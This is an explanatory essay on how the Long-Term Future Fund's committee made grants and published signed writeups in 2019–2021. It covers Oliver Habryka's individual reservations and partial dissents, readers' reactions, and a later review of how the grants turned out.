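# Individual reasoning and published disagreement in the Long-Term Future Fund's grant reports

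## What is the Long-Term Future Fund, and who spoke in its grant reports?

The Long-Term Future Fund is a pool of charitable donations that a small committee grants to people and organisations trying to improve humanity's long-term prospects. In a public question session for donors, the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) said its main concern was global catastrophic risks, especially those from advanced artificial intelligence and pandemics. Many of its grants go to individuals, such as a doctoral student who wants more time for AI safety research.

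The fund belongs to EA Funds, a donation platform that grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. In 2019 the platform was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity registered in Britain and the United States. According to CEA's *EA Funds* (2018), CEA built the platform in early 2017 for donors who set up a recurring gift and rarely look at it again. CEA also thought it wasteful for every donor to repeat the same research when a few better-informed people could do it for all of them.

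Donors to the fund therefore let its managers choose where the money goes, and learn about the choices afterwards from a grant report, a public document that lists a round's grants and the reasons for them. The explanation of a single grant is called a writeup. In 2019, individual managers signed the writeups, and some included their own doubts.

### One manager, few grants

For its first year and a half, the fund had a single manager, Nick Beckstead. His main job was at Open Philanthropy, a much larger foundation, and he also ran a sister fund for the EA community. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* report (2017), he explained a grant of $14,838 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports researchers working on threats to humanity's survival. He wrote in the first person, starting with how he got the idea, and as the only manager he spoke for the whole fund.

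The fund made no further grants until the summer of 2018. Donors complained on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, that payouts were rare and had no published schedule, and that the updates contained little information. By July 2018, more than $1 million had accumulated. CEA acknowledged that it had moved staff to other projects earlier that year and said it regretted not being more open about this. By then it had begun showing each fund's current balance on the website, as donors had asked.

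Beckstead then gave away all the grant money he had left. The fund's share was $917,002, which he divided among four established organisations, with more than half going to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI safety. In his report *July 2018*, Beckstead (2018) explained the grants in only a few paragraphs. He had set the amounts roughly in proportion to each organisation's number of staff, with some extra for MIRI, and he suggested that grantees spend the money on saving their employees' time. For his opinion of each organisation, he referred readers to write-ups that Open Philanthropy had already published.

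He had already told CEA that he wanted to step down. The plan had been for him to use the fund for grants he liked but could not make through Open Philanthropy, but there were fewer of those than he expected. Looking for more would have taken time he thought he could use better in his main job.

### A committee of volunteers

In late October 2018, CEA replaced Beckstead with a committee chaired by Matt Fallshaw, a technology entrepreneur. The other members were Helen Toner, who works on AI policy; Oliver Habryka, who worked on the discussion site LessWrong; Matt Wage, who had long donated from his own earnings; and Alex Zhu, who had co-founded a software company. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser, alongside Jonas Vollmer of the EA Foundation.

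CEA's *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* listed reasons for using teams that included a wider range of perspectives and more capacity for detailed writeups. When a commenter pressed the point, CEA agreed that donor feedback had largely inspired the changes. CEA planned three rounds of grants a year. It thought the biggest danger was probably that a team would fail to agree or fall into bad group dynamics, so it let each team choose how to make decisions.

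The managers were unpaid. In a question session with donors that December, Habryka said he expected to spend three or four hours a week on the fund, rising to about 15 in the busiest weeks, and thought his colleagues would spend less (Long-Term Future Fund, 2018). One donor calculated that if each of the five managers gave 150 hours a year, valued at $300 an hour, the fund was using $225,000 of donated labour annually. He guessed that this might equal a quarter of the money it gave away.

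The new committee still wrote its first report collectively. *Long Term Future Fund November grant decisions* (Zhu, Toner and colleagues, 2018) carries all five managers' names and uses "we" throughout. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* report (2018) gives a total of $95,500 for four grantees, and the managers admitted that they had run out of time to evaluate many promising applications.

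When a donor asked the fund's managers in the December session what criteria they used, Habryka replied that each of them would probably answer quite differently, and gave only his own view. He intended to judge a project by whether his picture of the world implied that the plan would work, and he did not want a scoring rubric. Another manager advised donors to ask each manager such questions individually. Four months later, the grant reports took the same individual approach.

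### How the committee decided in April 2019

The April 2019 round was much larger. Applications had been open for about a month when the fund received an unexpected donation of about $715,000, and the committee reopened them for two more weeks. Nearly 100 people and organisations applied. The managers recommended 23 grants worth $923,150, almost as much as the fund had paid out in its history until then.

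In its report, the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) described its method in half a sentence, as a mixture of independent voting and consensus discussion. A reader pointed out in the comments that without more detail, the grants could look like one person's opinions. Habryka then gave a fuller account.

The committee listed every application in a shared spreadsheet with a column for each manager and adviser. Working mostly alone, they each scored the applications from −5 to +5, abstaining where they had a conflict of interest (a tie to the applicant that could bias the decision). The managers then met by video and discussed every application that at least one person favoured. Between meetings they interviewed some applicants, contacted references and argued in pairs. Scores changed a good deal as a result. By the end, almost every successful application had at least two fairly strong supporters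 and a combined score above 3.

Some managers disliked this. Habryka thought that adding up scores favored proposals that everyone found vaguely good but nobody was excited about. So in the second half of the review period, the committee had each manager propose how to spend 15% of the budget and, separately, 45% of it. A grant in a manager's 15% share went ahead mostly at that manager's discretion, unless a colleague vetoed it. The committee then added up the proposals from the 45% shares until the money ran out.

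The second method could have given individual managers much more power, since their five 15% shares would have let 75% of the budget go to projects that only one manager had chosen. It produced nearly the same list of grants as the first, adding one and removing another, and the committee adopted it.

The managers kept adjusting the system. Later in 2019, Habryka described a spreadsheet in which each manager could enter a suggested amount as well as a vote. He said any manager could veto any recommendation.

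Even then, the committee could only recommend grants. CEA had to confirm that each one fitted its charitable purposes and that it could make the payment. The managers published their reasoning on the EA Forum before CEA had finished these checks, and Habryka guessed that one or two grants would fall through. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* report (2019), the official version, lists 21 grants worth $875,150 and names the two recommendations that CEA did not approve. One, for Lauren Lee, did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. CEA later declined a revised version as outside the fund's historical scope, and a private donor paid for it. Another private donor funded the second, a plan to give books to mathematics olympiad contestants, before CEA had decided.

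### Who wrote the writeups

The manager who was most excited about a grant usually wrote it up, if they had time. Write-ups ran from two sentences to several pages, depending largely on how much time the manager had. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* report (2019), which covered 13 grants worth $415,697, followed the same rule with a few marked exceptions. By then the committee had four members. According to CEA's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019), Fallshaw was leaving and Wage was taking over as chair.

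The work was divided very unevenly in April. The report has 15 writeups under Habryka's name, though he and one commenter both gave the number as 14.

| Manager | Writeups, April 2019 | Grants they cover | Usual pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Habryka | 15 | $649,000 | I |
| Matt Wage | 4 | $166,250 | we |
| Alex Zhu | 3 | $90,000 | I |
| Helen Toner | 1 | $17,900 | we |
| Matt Fallshaw | 0 | none | none |

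The individual voice that the 2019 reports became known for was mostly Habryka's. Wage and Toner signed their writeups but wrote as the committee's "we", with only a short paragraph or two on each grant. Zhu wrote as "I" and gave his personal reasons briefly. Habryka believed that funders in effective altruism gave too little feedback, and he wanted to set down the considerations that had actually influenced him, along with his biggest hesitations. He added that for some grants he could have given an argument that was easier to defend in public, but had chosen to give his real one.

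Wage's writeup on Ought, a nonprofit trying to apply ideas from AI alignment, reprints the committee's text from November. The five managers had called Ought's approach "interesting and worth trying" and its team strong. All five could presumably accept that wording, as a joint statement usually requires, but a reader can't tell from it whether all five mildly liked Ought or two loved it and a third had doubts. In a signed writeup, a manager can express doubts that the others don't share.

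The drawback is that each writeup represents only its author's view. Habryka told one applicant that his assessment was "necessarily only a fraction" of the fund's, and that readers saw so much of it mainly because he had the most time to write. Under the authorship rule, the person explaining a grant was normally its strongest supporter, and the report had no regular place for the views of the manager who liked it least.

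### What the veto kept out of print

Managers published two kinds of doubt about grants. A reservation is a doubt about a grant the manager supported or let pass. Published dissent is a statement that the manager would not have made a grant the committee made, or that colleagues made it for the wrong reasons. The two can be worded similarly. In April, Habryka wrote that he would probably not have recommended a grant to the researcher Alex Turner, or not such a large one, without the endorsement of other researchers he trusted. That is a reservation because he had their endorsement and recommended the grant.

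The veto helps to explain why the fund mostly published reservations. Any manager could stop a grant, so the report includes only grants that no manager chose to stop. A manager who thought a project would do real harm could veto it instead of criticizing it in print.

A grant could avoid a veto without every manager supporting it. Under the April scoring system, votes of +4, +3, 0, 0 and −2 would have totalled 5, above the usual threshold of 3, even with one manager against the grant. Under the system of budget shares, a grant could pass if one manager was enthusiastic and the other four said nothing. The fund did not publish individual scores, so readers could not tell such grants from unanimous ones. The managers certainly argued in private. Habryka mentioned long one-to-one conversations about whether certain causes and approaches could work at all, and about how much of the money should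 go to individuals.

It was even harder to see disagreements where a manager wanted to fund something and the committee did not, because the report named none of the roughly 75 unsuccessful applicants. Habryka would not identify them without their permission, but he offered public feedback to any who asked in the comments, and a handful did.

One of them was the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small research organisation. Its representative, Seth, answered Habryka's criticisms at length, evidently thinking they were why the application had failed. Habryka replied that he had given it "a broadly positive recommendation", though not a very positive one, and that addressing his colleagues' doubts would have mattered more than addressing his own.

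## What did managers disagree about in print?

Most of the doubts in the two 2019 reports came from the manager who had recommended the grant. Open disagreement with colleagues was rarer, and nearly all of it is in three writeups from August.

### Doubts about one's own grants

Alex Turner was a doctoral student in computer science who wanted more time to work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He had designed an "impact measure", a formula for how much an AI system changes its surroundings. In theory, designers could use it to make a paperclip-making AI stop at a few thousand paperclips instead of turning everything within reach into paperclips.

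In the Long-Term Future Fund's April report, Habryka recommended $30,000 for Turner, although he thought impact measures were very unlikely to lead to much progress on the core problems of alignment. He liked how Turner worked. Turner had reviewed mathematics textbooks in public on LessWrong, started on open problems before finishing the usual background reading, and soon produced new results. Habryka asked readers to treat the grant as an endorsement of this process, not of the research direction.

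Without other researchers' endorsement, he would have worried about drawing attention away from better approaches and bringing dubious philosophical assumptions into the field. He did not name these researchers or give their arguments, so readers learned more about his doubts than about the reasons that outweighed them.

The largest grant in April, $150,000, went to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Habryka thought the workshops had improved the way people in effective altruism argue and had brought many of them into work on existential risk. He was not sure this would continue. Several people who had built CFAR had left, and the current staff did not seem excited about the introductory workshops, which he valued most. He also thought they cared more about personal productivity, and less about finding the truth, than their predecessors had.

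Habryka recommended the grant partly because CFAR was short of money. It had skipped its autumn fundraiser because it did not want to ask for donations before investigating its mistakes over a community dispute panel. He feared that CFAR would have to lay off staff, and he chose an amount that would keep it going until the next round. He also disclosed that he was technically a CFAR employee, because CFAR provided operational support to LessWrong. He said he felt free to criticise the organisation, but was slightly more hesitant to speak harshly of individuals who worked one floor away.

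By August he still had trouble understanding CFAR's long-term plans. He recommended another $150,000 anyway because he trusted its leaders' judgment, and he conceded that his evidence for this probably wouldn't convince anyone else. The Long-Term Future Fund withdrew the recommendation after a private donor offered to pay.

### Another funder's worries

The April report also includes concerns about the AI Safety Camp from Nicole Ross, who was outside the committee and worked on EA Grants, a separate CEA programme. The camp brings aspiring researchers together for several weeks of online work and then nine days in person. Ross had considered funding it too. She and Habryka agreed that the fund should make the $25,000 grant and that the announcement should summarise her concerns.

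Ross worried that the camp could put off very talented people if they had bad experiences there or found the other participants much weaker. She also thought the organisers might need help dealing with serious incidents such as sexual harassment.

Habryka said her concerns roughly matched his own. Reviews from earlier camps suggested to him that personal conflicts had affected many participants. He also thought the camp might become the main centre for alignment research in Europe, which would cause lasting problems if its quality was poor. Even so, he was fairly confident that the grant was a good bet because it cost little.

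He had wanted to talk to the organisers before recommending a renewal, but they applied again in the next round and he ran out of time. In August he recommended $41,000 and called it the grant he was most uncertain about. After signing off, he learned that some of the feedback he had received was about a different event with some of the same organisers. He added this to the writeup, where he had already said he would not fund another camp without investigating it much more thoroughly.

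### A second opinion on a housemate

Alex Zhu recommended $23,000 for Stag Lynn, who planned to spend a year improving his technical skills so he could contribute to AI safety. When the fund made the grant, Lynn was living with Zhu and doing odd jobs for him, an arrangement that lasted about a month and a half. To compensate for this connection, Zhu included notes from Habryka.

Habryka's notes are favourable, so the two managers agreed. Habryka cited Lynn's work on two summer programmes for gifted students and his results in mathematics olympiads, which Habryka considered one of the best predictors of success in AI safety research. The notes gave readers a judgment from someone who did not share a house with Lynn, although Habryka had also met him before.

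Managers did not include a colleague's view for every conflict of interest. In April, Habryka alone wrote up a $20,000 grant to Connor Flexman, who lived in the same group house, and listed this living arrangement among his reasons for hesitating. In August, Zhu disclosed friendships with two other grantees without adding a colleague's view.

### Three grants that Habryka might not have made

Habryka introduced the last three writeups in the August report by saying that at least one of his colleagues had been more enthusiastic about these grants than he was. If he had been the whole committee, he wrote, "we might have not actually made them". He wrote up the grants only because he had more time. He warned that these writeups were less representative of the fund's reasons than his others, and that the detailed views in them had not affected the decisions. He published those views because he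 expected them to predict his future recommendations.

The three grants came to $134,715, almost a third of the money in that round. Habryka's warning comes closest to published dissent in either 2019 report, but he hedged it with "might", and each writeup also includes a case for the grant. He did not say how he voted, but he could have vetoed any of the three grants and evidently chose not to.

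**Chris Chambers ($36,635).** Chambers, a professor at Cardiff, wanted to be released from teaching to promote Registered Reports full-time. In this format, before researchers collect any data, a journal reviews their plan and agrees to publish the study. Journals usually prefer positive results, so many negative ones are never published, and researchers can choose which outcomes to emphasise after seeing the data. Registered Reports make both problems less likely.

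Habryka thought clinical science would improve if more journals offered the format, but he objected to Chambers's larger goal of making it compulsory for all clinical trials, which he thought could leave clinical science worse off. He asked readers to imagine 100 possible treatments for a disease, each unlikely to work. At present, trials that fail end up in minor journals, while a trial that succeeds will probably get into a major one, where many people will read about it. If journals had to decide before seeing the results, all 100 trials would look equally unpromising. The major journals would turn them all down, and few people would hear about the treatment that worked.

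He also expected authors to explain their findings less clearly and to discuss what they mean for theory less well, because reviewers of a Registered Report do not assess either once the data are in. He thought the format would probably add to the paperwork that already slows medical research.

Most of this applies only if the format becomes compulsory, which Habryka thought very unlikely. He could imagine at most 10% to 30% of the top publications in a field using it. His arguments therefore count much more against Chambers's ambition than against the grant. He ended up calling the grant good, though he doubted that it addressed the core problems of science. He also saw it as a hedge, since better science in general would matter more if global catastrophes were less likely and further off than he believed. He did not say which of his colleagues had been more enthusiastic about Chambers,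 or why.

**Jess Whittlestone** received $75,080, the largest grant of the round, for a year of research at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. She would study how today's AI policy affects the long term and spend about 30% of her time learning machine learning.

Here Habryka did describe his colleagues' reasons, as he understood them. Whittlestone had worked at 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, in its early days and had helped with many effective altruism projects since, which gave the managers plenty of chances to judge her work. They trusted her judgment and valued her experience, but were more hesitant about CFI.

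In one of the papers Habryka looked at, she and three co-authors argued that published principles of AI ethics mean little until someone explains how to trade them off against each other, for example when using people's data would improve a service but reduce their privacy. He found this refreshing in a debate that he thought was mostly about public relations. But he had no idea how such papers could change the behaviour of companies that fear bad publicity and regulation, or how anyone could tell in advance which papers would. If she mainly wanted to influence public debate, he did not expect to be able to evaluate her work or recommend further grants for it.

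His sharpest objection was to her use of bioethics as a model. He considered bioethics "a terribly broken field" that had burdened medicine with impractical ethics boards and set ethicists against doctors. He thought it would be a catastrophe if AI ethicists and machine learning researchers ended up in the same position. His objection depends on this sweeping judgment of bioethics, which he supported with links to other people's essays but little argument of his own.

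He liked Whittlestone's blog much more, and named it as one of the main reasons he was excited about the grant. He also thought other funders would restrict her choice of research more. His disagreement with his colleagues was therefore only partly about whether to support her. They relied on her record, while he was persuaded mostly by her independent writing and had doubts about the policy work the grant would pay for.

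**Lynette Bye ($23,000).** Bye coached people in effective altruism on productivity and expected to hold more than 600 sessions with about 100 clients over the next year. The grant would let her charge staff at effective altruism organisations less than her usual $125 a call. Habryka thought young people rarely have enough work experience to make a living advising others on how to work. He thought Bye met this high bar, "but only barely".

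He was also wary of the roughly 60 testimonials on her website, because none mentioned anything negative. He argued that an unbiased sample would have included some complaints, so he couldn't learn much from the praise. He suspected she had selected the testimonials with a grant in mind. He preferred the approach of another applicant, who had asked people to write to the fund anonymously.

But he respected how organised and practical Bye was, and believed she would have noticed and moved on if her coaching were not working. Few clients described large gains but many described small ones, which he took as a sign of reliable coaching, and he thought reliable coaching was hard to find. Here he was relying on the same testimonials he had just discounted. He acknowledged part of this problem, saying that Bye's questions might have discouraged clients from reporting very good or very bad experiences.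 Again, he did not explain what his colleagues had seen in the application.

### The addendum on CFI and CSER

Whittlestone's grant would go to CFI, which would decide whether to keep employing her and would probably influence what she worked on. Habryka therefore examined CFI and its sister organisation, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). He wrote more about them than about Whittlestone, and most of it was unrelated to her, so he moved it to an addendum at the end of the report.

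The addendum critiques one article, "Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI", by the executive directors of the two centres, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. They argued that it was a mistake to divide the debate about AI into near-term and long-term camps, because decisions about today's systems, rules and institutions will have lasting effects. Habryka read this as an attempt to make peace between the camps by playing down their differences.

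Habryka began with the article's definition of long-term concerns, which covered both widespread job losses and AI that escapes human control. He thought the stakes were many times higher in the second case, and complained that the article's concrete examples were all of the first kind. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom the article cited on long-term issues, had classed unemployment as a short-term concern in his own book.

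Habryka then disputed two policy ideas. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had suggested that requiring AI decisions to be explainable would direct more money into transparent systems. Habryka replied that a machine learning system that decides on loans may have no reasons in the human sense, only a mass of correlations. Since nobody knew how to define explainability well enough to regulate it, he expected such a rule to be either ignored or harmful. They had also raised the possibility of a firm rule that only a human may decide to kill. Habryka responded by quoting the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who doubted that much would be gained if a 19-year-old in an office had to press a button whenever the instruction appeared on a screen.

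He also thought it unwise to link long-term risks to already politically divisive issues like unemployment, because this could make it harder to cooperate on those risks later.

Some of this criticism seems stronger than the article warranted. Habryka acknowledged that the article did not list the explainability rule as a recommendation, and that its repeated use of "could" left him unsure whether it endorsed the weapons rule. He also said he had started from the assumption that no government could yet introduce any good AI regulation. Someone without that assumption might find both ideas worth exploring.

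He believed that this article's problems were mostly representative of both institutions' wider strategy, and worried that their efforts to shape the AI policy debate might do more harm than good. He admitted that what he had written did not sufficiently justify this claim, which also rested on conversations and other reading that he did not set out. He included it so that people could predict his future recommendations, and because it might start a discussion that would change his mind. He did credit the institutions with giving researchers a place at Cambridge and a lot of freedom, and named Whittlestone and an earlier grantee, Shahar Avin, as examples.

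### The reports of 2020 and 2021

The managers published four more reports between April 2020 and May 2021. These reports record no votes against grants that the fund made, and no manager says in them that he or she would have turned a grant down. The two 2019 reports record no such votes either.

The clearest disagreement is in the Long-Term Future Fund's September 2020 report and concerns a $75,000 grant for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Habryka was sceptical of safety research that stays close to mainstream machine learning, and added that most of the other managers probably did not share this view. He said several authors had been forced to cut the most important contributions to alignment from their papers to get through peer review. He was also unsure how much CHAI would achieve after the departure of Rohin Shah,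 whose work accounted for much of its value to him. He put the chance that he would change his mind about the value of such grants at about 20%, and thought his colleagues were less likely to change theirs. He still supported this grant, as they did, so the disagreement was about how good CHAI's approach was.

A different manager, Evan Hubinger, who was serving temporarily, wrote up CHAI's next grant, of $48,000, in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report. He had "a very high opinion" of CHAI's ability to produce good alignment researchers, and his main worry was that a bad engineer can be worse than none. Donors who read both reports could compare two managers' views of CHAI, which was seldom possible within a single report because of the rule of one author per grant.

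The fund supported people at CFI and CSER even after Habryka criticized both organizations. In November 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) gave $4,455 to a research assistant moving to Cambridge to work for Whittlestone at CFI. The May 2021 report includes $6,917 for a project by Whittlestone and Avin, both at CSER by then. Helen Toner and Asya Bergal, the managers who explained these grants, did not mention the addendum.

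In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) report, the adviser Jonas Vollmer wrote that some managers, whom he did not name, had initially been sceptical of a $17,000 grant to Pablo Stafforini for an encyclopedia of effective altruism. Earlier attempts had petered out, and Stafforini had not explained who would maintain this one. Stafforini's answers to follow-up questions reassured Vollmer, but he still put the chance of good long-term maintenance at 35%.

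Habryka also returned to some of his own doubts from 2019. When Turner received a second $30,000, Habryka was still sceptical of impact measures, but Turner's work had made him substantially more open to them. Habryka recommended a third $30,000 grant in May 2021. For the AI Safety Camp, he carried out the investigation he had called for, surveying some past participants and talking to others. He concluded that the camp still offered too little mentoring. However, some alumni had benefited a great deal and none reported serious harm, so he recommended $85,000.

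The managers twice revealed how the whole committee had judged a grant. In November 2020 they said they had unanimously approved up to $40,000 for a doctoral student who wished to remain anonymous. Because donors could not check this grant themselves, the managers also asked Shah, who had no connection with the fund, to review it. In May 2021 they reported the scores for John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher who received $35,000. Four of the six managers gave him the highest possible score, one gave a lower score, and one did not score the application. They did not say who gave the lower score or how low it was.

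## What did readers learn, and could they be misled?

A reader criticized a $28,000 plan to give mathematics olympiad contestants copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a 2,000-page piece of fan fiction meant to teach scientific thinking. The reader saw no evidence that this was among the best uses of the money. In the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's April report, Habryka defended his practice of publishing his real reasons. He argued that grantmakers should back whatever they think will do the most good, even when they can't easily pass their evidence on to others. He added that they should then put a lot of effort into explaining what they can, and look for counterarguments that might change their minds.

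Many of the fund's grants depended on a manager's impression of someone's judgment, or on a reference from a researcher the manager trusted. If the fund had paid only for projects it could justify to a stranger, it would have had to turn many of these down. It could also have made the same grants and published tidier reasons than its real ones, but a reader who refuted those reasons would probably not have affected its next decision.

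Habryka also wanted donors to know that the fund would support early-stage and odd-looking projects, so that they could decide whether to give. He described his general beliefs about a field as well as the specific project, hoping to help people predict what he would recommend later. He wanted to give applicants the feedback that funders usually had no time to write.

### What readers said they gained

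Many commenters on the April report were enthusiastic. One disagreed with some of the grants but thought "significantly more favorably" of the fund because of the detail. Another found the report more informative than a typical one from GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for its openness, and said they had learned from it what kinds of projects they could propose to the fund. A third argued that effective altruism had too few people able to assess projects, and that discussing grants in public would spread what was still "insider knowledge". During the fund's December 2020 question session, a reader told Habryka that they had benefited greatly from his public writing about the fund.

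These comments come from people who cared enough to write, and they are better evidence of increased trust in the fund than of improved ability to judge its grants. The detail also put some people off. The reader who objected to the olympiad books thought a newcomer who saw that grant and its rationale would be "utterly disenchanted" with the whole movement.

When a reader asked why the fund rejected applications, Habryka said that a plan sometimes seemed good but he had no time to find out whether the applicant could carry it out. He thought this was probably why so many grantees were people the managers had already dealt with. Assessing a stranger properly would take at least five more hours, and often ten. Several readers objected that this was unfair to people without connections, and suggested paid staff or outside reviewers.

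In a few exchanges, readers did more than praise or complain. Habryka posted his feedback to the EA Hotel, which gave people working on effective altruism projects free lodging in Blackpool. One of his criticisms was that its founders had been too eager for press coverage. Greg, who ran the hotel, replied that *The Economist* and *The Times* had approached him, that a *Times* journalist had turned up at the door with a photographer, and that the hotel had since refused about 20 requests. Habryka, who might have gone on believing the criticism if he hadn't published it, added a note to his feedback saying that he now considered it mostly false.

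Jeffrey Ladish asked for money to study how humanity could recover from a collapse of civilisation. Habryka published five questions whose answers would affect whether he thought such work deserved more funding, such as whether losing less than 90% of the population could lead to a complete collapse. Ladish spent a couple of months on the subject and gave tentative answers. He concluded that only governments could do much to prepare for rebuilding and that he lacked the skills for a project on that scale, so he turned to other risks. Neither he nor the hotel received a grant in April, but both got useful feedback from the fund.

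Predicting the fund's decisions was harder, because knowing what one manager was inclined to do did not necessarily tell readers what the committee would do. Habryka had told the hotel that he would probably recommend a grant in a coming round, but the Long-Term Future Fund's August report does not list the hotel among its grantees. The hotel may not have applied again, or Habryka or his colleagues may have decided against a grant.

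### How a reader could go wrong

Readers could easily mistake Habryka's opinion for the fund's, as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute did. Habryka began the public copy of his feedback to the institute by saying that his opinions on the application were weak and that readers should not take them as representative of the fund. Seth, the institute's representative, wrote that the institute would have described its audience more clearly if it had known how much the audience mattered. Habryka answered that he did not know whether his colleagues had cared about the audience. When Habryka explained again that his opinions did not represent the fund's, Seth suggested telling other applicants too, because "It was not obvious to me."

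Careful readers made a similar mistake about who ran the committee. Sempere's (2021) review of the fund's early grants, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, described the committee as being under the leadership of "Habryka et. al.", but its chair was Matt Fallshaw.

Readers could also get a weak account of why the fund had made a grant. Habryka warned readers to discount his doubts in the Chambers, Whittlestone and Bye writeups, but this was no substitute for the arguments of the managers who had been keener. One reader had to ask why Chambers was the right person to fund. The reply in the comments was that no one else had applied with a similar project in that round, and that 140 journals had already adopted the publishing format he promoted. A short note from the grant's strongest supporter would have helped readers more than Habryka's warning did.

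Habryka was most concerned that people would add up his criticisms. In the August report he warned that this would give an inaccurate impression of his view of the round, which was highly positive. He gave two reasons for criticising almost everything he recommended. He spent a lot of time thinking about what ideal projects in these areas would look like, so he could see how each real one fell short. He could also choose only from the people who had applied, and he often recommended a project because it was good enough and one of the few of an important type. For example, he supported Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg's fiction about existential risk partly because nobody else had applied to do anything like it.

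He promised to say so plainly if he ever thought the supply of good grants had run out. He also estimated, in what he called a very rough guess, that the August round was about 25% less cost-effective than April's. He still thought the grants were a much better use of money than giving to the largest organisations in the field or choosing a charity after a little personal research. Donors learned much more from these judgements than they could have worked out from the individual writeups. But he did not explain how he had reached 25%, and the estimate was his own, not the committee's.

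Candor could still count against a grant. One reader of the April report estimated that 20 of the 23 recommendations, worth $673,150, were for projects that small donors and large foundations would probably have missed. For a more conservative estimate, the reader removed four grants that several commenters had questioned, which left $535,150, or 58% of the round. Habryka had written up all four, and the reader mentioned that he had expressed uncertainty about some of them in the writeups. The conservative estimate still included $50,000 for Lucius Caviola, a psychologist, although Wage's writeup of that grant offered little evidence beyond the good opinion of an academic the managers trusted.

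This may be partly a coincidence, since Habryka wrote most of the writeups and covered some of the strangest projects. But some managers in the same report list their doubts and others don't, so a reader can't tell whether a writeup without doubts means that the grant was safer or that the manager was less forthcoming.

### Did the doubts match the results?

If the published doubts were informative, the grants that managers had doubts about should have turned out worse on average than the others. The fund did not check this systematically. Habryka said in April that he would like to follow up on grants but that none of the managers had the time. He expected to look at past results when grantees reapplied, which would miss anyone who didn't.

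Sempere made the first broad attempt to assess how the grants had turned out, at the suggestion of Ozzie Gooen, who had received grants from the fund. He looked at the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, so grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grant, aiming for 80% of the value in 20% of the time. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest, and sorted the other 23 by how well they had met expectations.

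| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30% to 40%. By his own count, 11 of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. He was partly disappointed, but thought the result might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. A funder that backs long shots in the hope of a few great successes should expect many failures.

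More than a third of the money went to grants with very little information, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. Sempere at first assumed that people with no visible results had probably failed. When he followed up on some of them, he found they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

His study can't show whether the managers' doubts were justified, because he kept most of the individual ratings private. He worried that a bad public review would hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, especially if he was wrong about them. He showed the full version to some of the fund's managers, and some found it at least somewhat useful. He published two ratings as examples, both for grants that Habryka had written up.

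Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. Habryka was "pretty confident" in the grant, and his only notable doubt was about a collaboration that Miles proposed in an earlier application. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere added that the real test was whether the videos led to more researchers, more donors or some wider change, but he could not measure that.

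The other example was a $50,000 grant to Vyacheslav Matyuhin for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow. Habryka liked the group's emphasis on careful thinking but feared that it would lose this as it moved closer to effective altruism, and he knew of no major insights or unusually talented people it had produced. In Sempere's rating, the grant was as successful as expected. He relied largely on Matyuhin, who said that the money had kept the centre going until 2020 and that the centre now held 8 to 12 online events a week.

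So the grant with fewer doubts did better, but two examples prove almost nothing, and Sempere did not pick them at random. He chose one because Miles was a public figure whose numbers were easy to find, and asked Matyuhin's permission for the other. The rating scale is also an awkward way to test whether doubts were justified, because a project can easily meet low expectations.

More suggestively, Sempere observed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. If that holds up, readers should pay attention when a manager says that an applicant has little to show so far, as Habryka did about Connor Flexman. It would not help them judge Habryka's doubts about research directions or an organisation's culture.

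Sempere also found the reasoning behind some grants opaque, despite the longer writeups, and thought managers sometimes knew more than they chose to publish. He had studied the reports more closely than most donors would.

### A funder that wrote less

Open Philanthropy, where Beckstead worked, explained its grants much more briefly. Grilo (2024) looked at the largest grant in each of Open Philanthropy's 30 focus areas in *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy’s large grants …*. These grants averaged $14.2 million, roughly 15 times the Long-Term Future Fund's whole April 2019 round. The main text of their writeups averaged two and a half paragraphs, and for 23 of the 30 grants it was a single paragraph. Grilo wanted the foundation to publish more of its reasoning.

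His figures are from February 2024. The foundation has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving, according to an editor's note on Berger's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024).

Open Philanthropy at first aimed to explain itself so fully that outsiders could understand and criticise every decision. In *Why we don't write in detail about every grant*, it said it had confused this goal with a less demanding hope, that funders would increasingly publish their research, reasoning and mistakes so that others could learn from them. It thought the more demanding goal was right for GiveWell, which exists mainly to make recommendations to the public, but not for itself.

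By that reasoning, the Long-Term Future Fund should explain itself more like GiveWell, because it asks the public for money and donors need some basis for trusting it. But CEA had built the platform for people who did not want to study every grant. A report that opened with an overall judgment and put the details underneath, as Habryka's August note began to do, would serve both kinds of donor.

A single paragraph in the institution's voice avoids most of the confusion that Habryka's writeups caused. Readers won't mistake it for one employee's opinion, or add up its criticisms, because it contains none. But it also gives outsiders little to correct. If the EA Hotel had received only a polite paragraph, Greg would not have known that he needed to explain about the journalists.

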